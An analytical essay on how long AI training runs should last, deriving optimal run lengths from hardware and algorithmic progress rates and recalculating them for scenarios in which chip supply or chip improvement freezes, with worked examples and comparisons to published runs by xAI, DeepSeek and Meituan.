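# Longer AI training runs as a substitute for more chips when hardware stops improving

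## Training compute, run length and what a hardware freeze means

The amount of computation used to train an AI model depends on how many chips the developer uses, how fast they are and how long they run. Since 2020 the developers of the largest language models have increased all three, and the total has grown about fivefold every year, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI. The first two depend on a supply of new hardware. If a developer cannot get more chips or better ones, how much more computation can it add by training for longer?

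### What happens in a training run

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During a training run, a developer's computers continuously adjust these parameters using data, over weeks or months. At each step, the model produces an output, and the training program measures the error and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The program then repeats this with the next batch of data. The run length is the calendar time from the start of the run to its end.

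Large runs usually begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a large body of text. Reinforcement learning often follows. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This later phase has become more important. The second International AI Safety Report, in a passage that *AI Safety* (2026) quotes, attributes a growing part of the improvement in AI capabilities to techniques that developers apply after the initial training. The distinction matters little for counting computation, because both phases use chips for a period of time.

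That computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* defines a FLOP as one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of floating-point numbers, the format computers use for numbers with a fractional part. FLOP measure an amount of computation, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, usually abbreviated FLOP/s. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026) illustrates the difference with Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Its rated peak is 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so it can perform at most 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP in one hour.

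### The compute identity

Training compute is the total number of operations in a run, and it is a product of four factors:

training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × time

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) gives this formula as one of two ways for an outsider to estimate a model's training compute. The other starts from the model's design. It counts two operations per connection for each training example, then multiplies by three to include the work of calculating how to adjust the parameters. For an ordinary language model, that comes to roughly six operations per parameter per token of training text. Because both methods estimate the same total, the extra compute from a longer run must go into a larger model, more data, or further passes over the old data.

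Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that training achieves. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Sevilla and colleagues recommended assuming 30% for large language models, and Epoch AI now gives 30–50% as typical for large runs on many chips.

For example, suppose a developer trains on 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. The B200 belongs to the Blackwell generation, which accounts for most current spending on AI chips; Epoch AI notes that Nvidia has only recently started to ship the next generation, Rubin. In Epoch AI's sales data, one B200 counts as about 2.53 H100s. That ratio compares peak 8-bit speeds, but *AI Chip Sales* explains that the choice of number format rarely changes such ratios much. The B200's 16-bit peak should therefore be near 2.53 times the H100's 989 trillion FLOP/s, or 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

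Let utilisation be 40%, the middle of the typical range, and let the run last 120 days, which is 1.037 × 10^7 seconds. That is close to the length of a frontier run in mid-2025, if one reads it off the trend that Epoch AI fitted to such runs. Then:

100,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 1.037 × 10^7 ≈ 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP

This calculation is for an invented developer and assumes that all the chips train for the whole 120 days. The total would be 0.8 × 10^27 at 30% utilisation and 1.3 × 10^27 at 50%. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI understands to be common at the major laboratories, would roughly double the peak speed, and would also double the total if utilisation stayed the same.

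Epoch AI has listed xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The example uses twice that, but its 100,000 chips equal about 253,000 H100s, only a sixth of the capacity of the largest known data centre. Developers rarely publish the compute behind their newest models, so some may well have exceeded 10^27 FLOP already.

In the identity, months and chips are interchangeable. Running 100,000 chips for 240 days yields as many operations as running 200,000 of the same chips for 120 days. In practice the two differ, because a longer run delivers its model later, suffers more breakdowns and ties the developer to older methods. While hardware and methods are improving, there is also an optimal run length, beyond which the developer would do better to start later.

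### Three kinds of freeze

"No more chips" can mean several things, and they affect different factors of the identity.

In a *design freeze*, the number of chips can keep rising, but new chips are no better than old ones. This would end the growth in speed per chip, which Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts at about 1.6× a year since 2015. Part of that growth may be running out even without a freeze. Chip designers gained a lot of speed by moving from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit or even 4-bit formats, which can't shrink much further.

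In a *stock freeze*, no new chips arrive, but the developer can repair failed ones or replace them from spares. The number of chips and their speed stay constant, so the developer can increase training compute only by raising utilisation or training for longer.

In a *shrinking stock*, no new chips arrive and the developer cannot replace the ones that fail, so the number of chips falls as the run goes on. Epoch AI's sales data are of little help in estimating this decline because they leave out retired chips, which is reasonable while new sales far exceed retirements. Once sales stop, how long the chips last becomes important, but Epoch AI says only that AI hardware generally lasts several years and that the exact figures are in dispute.

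The most abrupt cause of a hardware freeze would be the loss of production in Taiwan. TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, including those that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design, and most of its plants are on the island. A war, a blockade or a severe earthquake could cut off almost every developer's supply of new chips at once. Spare parts would also become scarce, so a developer's stock of chips could stop growing and then shrink within the same training run.

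Export bans affect only some countries. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and has since tightened the rules repeatedly and loosened some of them. These controls are far from a complete freeze, because Huawei makes its own Ascend chips and smugglers bring in others. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's computing capacity. A developer under such a ban can still get some chips but not the best ones, so its situation is closer to a design freeze than to a stock freeze.

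Memory shortages work more gradually. Every leading AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive type made mostly by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Epoch AI considers the supply of this memory perhaps the tightest constraint on chip production as of late 2025. A shortage slows deliveries for everyone, and a developer at the back of the queue might receive nothing for months.

Governments could also agree to cap the performance of new chips, which would produce a design freeze, or their number, which would produce a stock freeze. Longer runs could not get around a cap on training compute itself, because compute is calculated by multiplying run time by the number of chips and their performance. Several governments already attach legal duties to models above a compute threshold, but these rules do not prohibit larger runs.

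The identity counts only the chips in the run, and a developer usually has many more. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and its computing in 2025 was split roughly equally between research and development and serving users. Most of the research half goes to experiments, if the pattern Epoch AI found for 2024 still holds. A developer whose stock of chips is frozen could therefore enlarge a run by taking chips away from its customers or its researchers. Isolating the effect of a longer run requires holding the number of chips in it fixed.

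### What a freeze would interrupt

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were in operation if installation takes one quarter. The world's stock tripled that year.

Epoch AI has published two growth rates for computing power that are easy to mix up. The first is 3.3× a year since 2022, a doubling every seven months, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7× to 4.1×. Epoch AI presents it as growth in total capacity, but the researchers fitted it to quarterly sales. The period also includes 2023, when sales grew about sixfold after the launch of ChatGPT. The second rate, an October 2026 finding by Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, is for computing power sold per quarter, which has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, or a doubling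 every nine months.

The second figure is the better guide to what a freeze would interrupt now, since it leaves out the 2023 surge. It describes new sales, but if sales keep growing at a steady rate the total stock ends up growing at that rate too. At 2.5× a year, three fifths of all the capacity in existence is less than a year old. Now suppose a developer's share of world capacity is constant, and its deliveries stop. After one year it has 40% of the computing power it would otherwise have had, and after two years 16%. (These are calculations from the 2.5× rate. Chips already sold but not yet installed would soften the first few months.)

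A design freeze would be less disruptive. The large cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and performance per dollar has risen by about 49% a year since 2023. Together these imply growth of about 2.5× a year (1.7 × 1.49), which matches the observed growth in sales of computing power. Without better chips, growth would fall to 1.7× a year, provided that budgets keep rising at the same pace and chip prices stay constant. The first condition is doubtful, because Epoch AI expects AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, nearly 1% of the world's economic output, and sees no guarantee that rapid growth will continue after that.

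### Better methods count as well

AI progress comes from better methods as well as better hardware. Algorithmic progress is the yearly factor by which better methods cut the compute needed for a given result. If the factor is 3, a result that takes 9 × 10^26 FLOP today will take 3 × 10^26 in a year and 1 × 10^26 in two.

This makes raw operation counts a poor way to compare runs from different years. Effective compute accounts for better methods by multiplying training compute by the efficiency of the method. With the same factor of 3, the 10^27 FLOP in the worked example would, using next year's methods, be equivalent to 3 × 10^27 FLOP with today's. A developer whose hardware is frozen can therefore still raise its effective compute. How quickly is uncertain, because researchers also need chips for the experiments they run to find better methods.

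A developer applies these methods through a recipe, which consists of the model's architecture, the data, the optimiser (the rule that turns measured errors into changes to the parameters) and the training settings. Much of the recipe is hard to change during a run. If a developer starts a twelve-month run in January with the best recipe it has, its own researchers may know a better one by December, and a rival that started in September may already be using it. The training data may also have aged, leaving the finished model with little knowledge of the past year's events. Staleness is the loss from finishing a run with a recipe or data older than what is available by then. Unless the developer can update the run along the way, staleness grows with each month added to the run.

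## Calculating the best run length while hardware improves

When computers get faster every year, a long calculation can finish sooner if it starts later, because a scientist who waits can buy a faster machine and overtake a colleague still running on an older one. The same reasoning limits how long an AI developer should train a model while chips and methods are improving.

### The 1999 waiting argument

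In 1999 Gottbrath, Bailin and other astronomers at the University of Arizona worked out how large a calculation must be before waiting to start it on faster hardware would finish it sooner. They wrote the paper, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, in two days and partly as a joke, but the mathematics is sound.

They took Moore's law to mean that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. Let N be the number of months a job would take on today's machine. After a wait of s months, a new machine is 2^(s/18) times as fast, so the job finishes at:

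finish time = s + N × 2^(−s/18)

Waiting raises the first term and shrinks the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best wait:

s* = t_c × ln(N / t_c), where t_c = 18 / ln 2 ≈ 26 months

The 26 months are the time computers take to become e times (about 2.72 times) as fast. For a job that would take less than 26 months today, the formula gives a negative wait, so the scientist should start at once. A longer job finishes sooner if the scientist waits before starting it. For a job of 41.2 months, the best wait is one year. The job then takes 26 months on the new machine and finishes after 38, about three months earlier than if it had started immediately. With a 40-month job, the scientist could wait 25 months and still finish at roughly the same time as a colleague who started immediately.

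After the optimal wait, a job of any size takes 26 months on the new machine. A bigger job has a longer optimal wait.

Other scientists took the rule seriously. *Computational Asteroseismology*, a work on modelling the interiors of stars, cites the rule after describing a parallel computer built for the project. Processor speeds had quadrupled in the short time since that computer was finished. *Simulations* (2012) restates the argument with a time constant of 2.17 years (the same 26 months) and warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will eventually fail.

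### From a fixed job to a fixed deadline

*The longest training run*, written for Epoch AI by Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), adapts the argument to AI. The astronomers wanted to finish a fixed job early, whereas the AI developer has a fixed budget and deadline T and wants as much training compute as possible by then. The developer chooses only the date S on which to buy chips and start training.

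Let H(t) be the computing speed that one dollar of hardware provides if the developer buys it at time t. It grows exponentially:

H(t) = H(0) × e^(g × t)

Here g is the continuous growth rate, which is the natural logarithm of the yearly factor. Hardware that improves 1.35× a year has g = ln 1.35 = 0.30. If the developer keeps the same chips throughout, the compute per dollar by the deadline is speed multiplied by time:

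F = H(S) × (T − S)

A later start raises H(S) and lowers T − S. To find the best start, differentiate with respect to S and set the result to zero:

dF/dS = H(S) × [g × (T − S) − 1] = 0

so T − S = 1/g

The best run length is therefore 1/g. Starting a run of L days one day later removes 1/L of the training time but improves the hardware by g, expressed as a daily rate. These two effects balance when L = 1/g. If the run is longer than that, the better hardware more than makes up for the lost day and the developer should start later, while a shorter run should start earlier.

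The best run length is 1/g, the time in which hardware improves by a factor of e. This is the same answer as in 1999, but with a slower growth rate. Epoch AI had found that the price-performance of graphics chips was doubling every 2.46 years, compared with every 18 months under Moore's law. That makes g = ln 2 / 2.46 = 0.281 and the best run length about 3.6 years.

Slower progress means longer runs. The size of the budget and the number of chips don't appear in the formula at all.

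### Adding budgets and better methods

A 3.6-year run would be far longer than developers' actual runs, and Sevilla and colleagues didn't expect to see one. Developers who wait to start a run gain other advantages besides better chips.

Budgets were growing much faster than hardware was improving. The compute used in large training runs was doubling every 6.3 months, a growth rate of 1.31 a year. Subtracting 0.28 for hardware improvement leaves 1.03 for growth in spending, or about 2.8× a year. A developer who waits can buy both better chips and more of them, so both rates count towards g. The best run length falls to 1/1.31 = 0.76 years, or 9.1 months.

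Algorithmic progress works the same way if the developer has to choose a training method before the run starts. Starting later brings a better method as well as better chips, so the quantity to maximise becomes effective compute. Sevilla and colleagues used Hernandez and Brown's measurement of a 44-fold efficiency gain over seven years, which gives a growth rate of ln 44 / 7 = 0.54 a year. Hardware and algorithms together grow at 0.82 a year, which makes the best run length 1.2 years. Adding budget growth raises the total to 1.85 a year and shortens the best length to 6.5 months.

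### Adding chips during the run

So far the developer has had to make do with the chips bought on the first day. In practice engineers can save a checkpoint, stop, and resume on a larger cluster. Let I(t) be the total budget available by time t, which grows at a rate g_I, and let I′(t) be the rate at which new money comes in. Writing g_H for hardware growth, the training compute by the deadline is now:

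F = H(S) × I(S) × (T − S) + ∫ H(u) × I′(u) × (T − u) du, with u running from S to T

The first term covers the chips bought at the start, which run for the whole period. The integral adds the chips bought at each later moment u, which run only for the time remaining. Differentiating with respect to S gives two pieces:

- from the first term, H(S) × I(S) × [(g_H + g_I) × (T − S) − 1]
- from the integral, −H(S) × I(S) × g_I × (T − S)

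The terms containing g_I cancel, leaving g_H × (T − S) = 1, so the best length is again 3.6 years. Rising budgets don't change it because money that arrives during the run can still buy chips for it, so the developer gains nothing by waiting for that money.

The cancellation fails once algorithms improve too. The developer can add chips to a run, but in this framework it can't replace the recipe. An early start therefore locks in an old recipe and then applies it to an ever larger cluster, and most of the computation takes place late in the run, when the recipe is most out of date. Sebastian DeLorenzo worked out this case, and Epoch AI added it to the article in May 2026. With g_S for the rate of algorithmic progress, the best length L satisfies:

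(1 + g_S / (g_I + g_H)) × g_H × L + (g_S × g_I / (g_I + g_H)²) × (e^((g_I + g_H) × L) − 1) = 1

The equation has no algebraic solution, but it can be solved quickly by trial and error. With the 2022 rates and L = 0.85 years, the left side is 0.34 + 0.66 = 1.00, so the best length is about 0.85 years, or 10.2 months.

The corrected results are as follows.

| What improves over time | Can the developer add chips mid-run? | Best run length |
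|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Makes no difference with a fixed budget | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and budgets | Yes | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | No | 1.2 years |
| Hardware, algorithms and budgets | Yes | 10.2 months |
| Hardware and budgets | No | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budgets | No | 6.5 months |

These figures supersede the article's opening summary, which is out of date in two places. The summary still gives a limit of under 3 months for developers who can't upgrade their hardware. That limit came from a sum that mistakenly used 3.84 instead of 1.03 for budget growth, giving a total of 4.66 and a best length of 2.5 months. Epoch AI corrected the calculation in June 2023, and the result became 6.5 months. The summary also gives 1.2 years for developers who can upgrade, but since DeLorenzo's addition, that figure holds only if budgets are constant.

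### Renting

These calculations assume that the developer buys its chips. A developer that rents pays by the chip-hour, so 1,000 chips for 100 days cost the same as 100,000 chips for one day. Shortening the run therefore doesn't reduce the compute its budget can buy, and waiting lets it buy more as prices fall. Its best plan would be to wait until just before the deadline and then train very briefly on an enormous number of chips.

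Sevilla and colleagues accept that their framework doesn't apply to a renter whose run uses a small fraction of the available capacity. Renting far more chips for a much shorter time isn't possible for the largest runs, because no cloud company has a hundred times the capacity of a frontier cluster idle for a day. Training also can't be divided among ever more chips, because each update to the parameters depends on the one before.

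### The 2025 update: 8.6 months

In 2025 Epoch AI recalculated the limit with newer growth rates: 1.35× a year for hardware price-performance and 3× a year for algorithms. The sum is short enough to do by hand:

g = ln 1.35 + ln 3 = 0.300 + 1.099 = 1.399

1/g = 0.715 years = 8.6 months

The 90% confidence interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

To see what this means for a developer, suppose the deadline is 24 months away and the budget is fixed. Hardware and algorithms together improve 1.35 × 3 = 4.05× a year. The table below counts effective compute in months of training with today's chips and today's recipe. (These are calculations from Epoch AI's two rates, for a developer that buys its chips on the day it starts and keeps one recipe throughout.)

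| Start after | Run length | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 24 months | 24 |
| 6 months | 18 months | 36 |
| 12 months | 12 months | 49 |
| 15.4 months | 8.6 months | 52 |
| 20 months | 4 months | 41 |
| 22 months | 2 months | 26 |

Starting at once and training for two years is the worst choice in the table, with less than half the effective compute of the best plan. But effective compute falls fairly slowly on either side of the best run length, so an error of a few months in estimating that length does not reduce it very much. A developer that trains for 12 months gets about 6% less effective compute than under the best plan, and one that trains for 4 months gets about 20% less.

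The older figure of 14 to 15 months was the 1.2-year result for hardware and algorithms combined. The new figure is shorter almost entirely because it uses a faster rate of algorithmic progress. The older rate, about 1.7× a year, came from Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold algorithmic gain in image recognition, which they measured before researchers had worked out how best to scale up language models. Sevilla and colleagues had already named this rate as the biggest uncertainty in their result and suspected that some kinds of progress were faster. The hardware rate rose only from 1.32× to 1.35× a year. With the old hardware rate and the new algorithmic one, the best run length would have been 8.7 months.

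Algorithms also account for most of the remaining uncertainty. Epoch AI's interval for algorithmic progress runs from 2× to 6× a year. With hardware improving at 1.35× a year, the best run length is 12.1 months at the low end of that interval and 5.7 months at the high end. Hardware's own interval, 1.25× to 1.47× a year, only moves the best length between 9.1 and 8.1 months. The 8.6-month estimate relies on the disputed 3× figure for algorithmic progress, so it is just as uncertain.

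Epoch AI left budgets out of the update on the grounds that developers can, with some engineering effort, add new chips to a run in progress. DeLorenzo's later result suggests that this isn't quite safe, because budgets cancel out only when algorithms don't improve. With the 2025 rates and spending that grows 1.7× a year, as the large cloud companies' capital spending has recently, the DeLorenzo equation gives a best run length of 7.4 months. With the 2.8× a year assumed in 2022, it gives 6.6 months. Both results fall within Epoch AI's interval, so I would treat 8.6 months as slightly too long for a developer with a growing budget and about right for one with a flat budget.

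### Testing the framework against practice

The stronger of the framework's two claims is that developers in practice trade run length against better hardware. The weaker is that a run much longer than the optimum will lose to a rival that started later.

There are two good reasons to doubt that developers make this trade. New generations of chips arrive every one to two years, so a developer who waits two or three months often gets no better chip. Sevilla and colleagues expected this to move the optimal run length by a few months at most. The framework also counts the whole cost of the chips against a single run, whereas a real developer goes on to use them for the next model, for experiments or for serving customers. A short run is therefore much less wasteful than the formula implies.

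The fixed deadline is also artificial, since most developers would accept a delay for a better model. *The longest training run* defends it with a selection argument. Many developers start runs at different times, and in any given quarter, the model trained with the most compute will come from the developer whose run was closest to the best length, whether or not anybody planned it.

A 2023 test compared the framework's limits with the lengths of actual training runs. It began with 746 runs from Epoch AI's datasets, but most had no known length, and only 95 remained after filtering. The longest, from 2019, lasted 4,320 hours, or six months. That was within every limit except the tightest at the time, 5.4 months, which accounted for hardware and budgets and used a faster estimate of algorithmic progress than the one used in 2022.

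The framework described developers' actual behaviour poorly. The average run used a type of chip released two and a half years earlier, so it got only about half the computing speed per dollar of the best available hardware. If developers were trading run length against chip quality, the longer runs in any given year should have used worse chips. This pattern appeared only in 2016, a year with just four runs.

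Longer runs also delivered more compute per dollar, even among the largest runs. This is partly because compute per dollar is speed per dollar multiplied by time. But these developers apparently had a lot to gain from longer runs, which wouldn't have been true if their runs had been near the optimal length. Researchers associated with EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, said they didn't plan around future hardware or methods because both were too hard to predict.

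In its reply, Epoch AI largely gave up the first claim but kept the second. It said that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see as training continues against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. The upper limit of about a year should still roughly hold as long as hardware and algorithms keep improving at their recent pace.

Pressure to release early only shortens runs, so it can't push a developer past the limit. Most of the limits held for every run in the sample, but this is weak evidence for the theory behind them, since developers who didn't care about the trade-off would have stayed below them too. The main support for the limit is therefore the arithmetic.

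### How long frontier runs take

Run lengths have been rising towards the limit. Epoch AI fitted a trend to 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by training compute at release. Their training time grew about 1.4× a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3× to 1.5×. If that continues, frontier runs will reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

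Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs. The share looks smaller more recently. If run length grows 1.4× a year and total compute grows 5× a year, longer runs account for ln 1.4 / ln 5, or about a fifth, of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

Most runs of known length are much shorter than the limit. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 90 to 100 days. Meta's Llama 3 took up to 90 days.

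The length of the training run for xAI's Grok 4 has to be inferred. Epoch AI estimates that the model took 246 million H100-hours, a figure that depends on assumptions about how far xAI scaled up from Grok 3. xAI's Colossus 1 data centre had the equivalent of 200,000 H100s in February 2025, according to Epoch AI. If every chip worked on the model the whole time, the run would have taken 1,230 hours, or 51 days. With half the chips, it would have taken 102 days.

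The newest figure for a very large model comes from a weaker source, the blogger alby13 (2026), who reported in April 2026 that Elon Musk had given about two months as the pretraining time for a 10-trillion-parameter Grok model. xAI chose to train seven models at once at its Colossus 2 data centre, although it could have used that capacity to make a single run larger or longer.

All of these runs are well below the trend line, which passes seven months in late 2026 and reaches 8.6 months in May 2027. The trend may have levelled off, or developers may not have disclosed their longest runs. Published lengths also tend to cover only pretraining, and reinforcement learning can add weeks or months.

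Taken at face value, the calculation implies that a two-month run is far shorter than optimal. In the worked example above, it yields only half the effective compute of an 8.6-month run that ends on the same day. Developers seem willing to accept this loss in exchange for an earlier release and the freedom to use their chips for other things. The gap also means that many of them could lengthen their runs considerably before reaching the limit.

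### Have developers short of chips trained for longer?

If longer training runs can substitute for more chips, one might expect developers with few chips to train for longer. Chinese companies under American export controls are the obvious example to check.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is the best-known case. Its full training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, according to DeepSeek's own report, as quoted in *DeepResearchEval* (2026). The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them, which works out to 57 days. xAI had about a hundred times as many chips for Grok 4 and trained it for roughly as long.

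Later runs outside the American frontier companies look similar. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, trained its 560-billion-parameter LongCat-Flash on more than 20 trillion tokens within 30 days, according to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025). The run used tens of thousands of accelerators.

Meituan trained the model's successor, LongCat-2.0, entirely on Chinese chips. The company's report, *LongCat-2.0*, says only that pretraining on 35 trillion tokens took "millions of accelerator-days". The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* puts the cluster at more than 50,000 chips. On 50,000 chips, two million accelerator-days would take 40 days, and four million would take 80. Meituan may therefore have trained for longer than it did the year before, but even 80 days is less than OpenAI needed for GPT-4.

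At the small end, the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a run of about 28 days on 128 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a South Korean model, goes further and explains how the developers planned their run. They had 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips and about 70 days, so they calculated a fixed compute budget from those figures and designed the model to fit it. The shortage of chips limited the size of the job, and the developers treated the schedule as fixed.

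Sorted by the number of chips, the runs show no sign that smaller clusters train for longer.

| Model | Chips | Run length |
|---|---|---|
| Index SLM | 128 Ascend 910B | about 28 days |
| A.X K2 | 512 B200 | about 70 days (planned) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800 | 57 days (calculated) |
| LongCat-Flash | tens of thousands of accelerators | up to 30 days |
| LongCat-2.0 | more than 50,000 Chinese chips | 40 to 80 days (calculated, for 2 to 4 million accelerator-days) |
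| Grok 4 | 200,000 H100-equivalents | 51 days (calculated, if all were in use) |

Six runs are a small sample, and they used chips of different speeds to train models for different purposes. Still, the number of chips varies by a factor of more than a thousand, while the run length varies by a factor of less than three.

Chinese developers say they coped with the shortage by becoming more efficient. In Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026), Moonshot AI's president, Yutong Zhang, said that the company could not simply scale up compute and had to concentrate on fundamental research. By the company's own measure in *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Kimi K3 improved about 2.5 times as much as its predecessor for a given amount of compute. For a 60-day run, a gain of that size is equivalent to another 90 days of training.

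MiniMax, another Chinese developer, gave a similar account in December 2026. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reported that its founder, Yan Junjie, rated the company's new M4 model at 50 out of 100 and blamed limited computing power. The team had responded by redesigning the whole system, and Yan cited a 55-fold rise in overall efficiency within two months. That figure shouldn't go into the run-length formula, because it isn't clear how much of the gain applies to training.

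Some of these companies may also have had more chips than they appeared to. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* examined the published parameters of Chinese models for traces of their starting values, which depend on the hardware that generated them. Six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies matched the older Hopper generation. The match shows that the starting values were generated on Blackwell chips. It is reasonable to infer that the models were also trained on them, but the match doesn't prove it.

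A developer with no way of getting more chips than the 2,048 that trained DeepSeek's V3 could still have trained the company's next large model by running them for longer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a Pro version that uses 49 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that is about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The V3 chips would have needed about 140 days for this at 40% utilisation, which is well within the 8.6-month limit.

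The formula predicts this absence of longer runs. The best run length is 1/g, where g depends on how fast hardware and methods improve, not on cluster size. A developer with 2,048 chips and one with 200,000 should therefore train for equally long if their hardware and methods improve at the same rates. Export controls left Chinese developers with fewer and worse chips, but the chips they could get kept improving, and so did their methods. Their record can't establish how developers would respond if hardware stopped improving, because that would change g.

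## Recalculating the best run length when hardware is frozen

So far g has been the sum of hardware growth and algorithmic progress. A freeze sets hardware growth to zero, so from here on g is algorithmic progress alone.

The formulas below take g as given, although a freeze might well lower it because researchers short of chips run fewer experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts algorithmic progress at about 3.5× a year, but in its model AI progress slows when compute grows more slowly.

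### Stock freeze

In a stock freeze, the developer has the same chips whether it starts today or next year. If it has N chips, starts at time S and must finish by the deadline T, then:

effective compute = N × e^(g × S) × (T − S)

This equation has the same form as the one for improving hardware, so it has the same solution. The best run length is 1/g. With algorithms improving 3× a year:

1/g = 1 / ln 3 = 0.910 years = 10.9 months

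Before the freeze the best length was 8.6 months, so freezing the hardware adds only 2.3 months. Improving algorithms were the stronger reason to wait, making up 79% of the combined growth rate before the freeze. If algorithms had stopped improving instead, while hardware still got 1.35× better each year, the best length would have risen to 40 months.

The extra 2.3 months also recover very little of the effective compute lost to the freeze. In the earlier example, a developer with 24 months until its deadline could get as much effective compute as 52 months of training with today's chips and today's recipe. If hardware freezes today and the developer keeps its run at 8.6 months, it gets the equivalent of 35 months. Lengthening the run to 10.9 months raises that to 36.

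Frontier runs have been getting 1.4× longer each year. On that trend, they would reach 10.9 months in early 2028, about nine months after reaching the old limit. Epoch AI suggested that developers who can't usefully train for longer could use more chips instead, by building clusters faster or spreading a run over several clusters. In a stock freeze, they could only use chips they already own.

### When the number of chips changes

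The other two kinds of freeze need a more general formula. Let N(u) be the number of chips at time u. Then:

effective compute = e^(g × S) × ∫ N(u) du, with u running from S to T

Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives:

∫ N(u) du = N(S) / g

The run should do as much work as it would complete in a time of 1/g at its starting speed. At 3× a year, 1/g is 10.9 months. A constant stock of chips takes exactly that long to do the work, a growing stock takes less time, and a shrinking stock takes more.

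In a design freeze, the developer can keep buying chips of the same quality and adding them to the run. If its budget grows at a continuous rate b and chip prices stay constant, the best length is:

L = ln(1 + b/g) / b

Setting hardware growth to zero in DeLorenzo's equation also lengthens the best run by only a month or so. If budgets grow about 2.8× a year (b = 1.03, the 2022 figure), the best length rises from 6.6 to 7.7 months. If they grow 1.7× a year, it rises from 7.4 to 8.9 months.

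A growing stock of chips favours a later start because the early weeks of a run contribute the least. At b = 1.03, the cluster almost doubles during the 7.7-month run, and the second half does 58% of the work. By starting later, a developer gives up some weeks of training on its smallest cluster but can use a better recipe when the cluster is largest. If engineers couldn't add chips during the run, the best length would fall to 1/(g + b), or 5.6 months.

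The assumption of constant prices may not hold. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a policy paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), found that renting an H100 cost more in 2026 than several years earlier. If chip prices rise, the stock of chips grows more slowly than the budget, and the best run length moves back towards 10.9 months.

In a shrinking stock, b becomes negative. If chips fail permanently at a rate d, then:

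L = −ln(1 − d/g) / d

With d = 9% a year, the best length is 11.4 months. The developer now has the most chips at the beginning, so if it delays, it loses its most productive weeks. The effect is small because methods improve far faster than the number of chips falls.

That result assumes the chips fail at the same rate before the run as during it, which is reasonable if the developer would use them for other work in the meantime. If the developer could instead preserve them by switching them off until the run starts, it would lose no chips by waiting, and the best length would be 10.5 months.

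The table gives the best length in months for different rates of algorithmic progress. (All figures are calculations from the formulas above. The first column of results uses hardware growth of 1.35× a year and a constant budget.)

| Algorithmic progress per year | Hardware still improving | Stock freeze | Design freeze, budget growing 2.8× a year | Shrinking stock, 9% lost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
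| 1.5× | 17.0 | 29.6 | 14.7 | 33.5 |
| 2× | 12.1 | 17.3 | 10.6 | 18.5 |
| 3× | 8.6 | 10.9 | 7.7 | 11.4 |
| 6× | 5.7 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 6.9 |

The best run length depends much more on the rate of algorithmic progress than on the kind of freeze. If algorithms improve 6× a year, a stock freeze adds one month to the best run, while at 1.5× a year it adds more than a year. If a chip shortage also slowed research, that slowdown could lengthen the best run more than the freeze itself does.

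### The cost of choosing the wrong length

For a given deadline, effective compute in a stock freeze is proportional to L × e^(−g × L). A run at half the best length gets 82% of the maximum, and a run at twice the best length gets 74%. These percentages don't depend on g, and they barely change in a design freeze or with a shrinking stock.

At 3× a year, a developer loses 18% by training for 5.5 months and 26% by training for 21.8 months. It loses less than 10% with any run between 7 and 16 months. A developer that ignored the freeze and kept to 8.6 months would lose about 3%.

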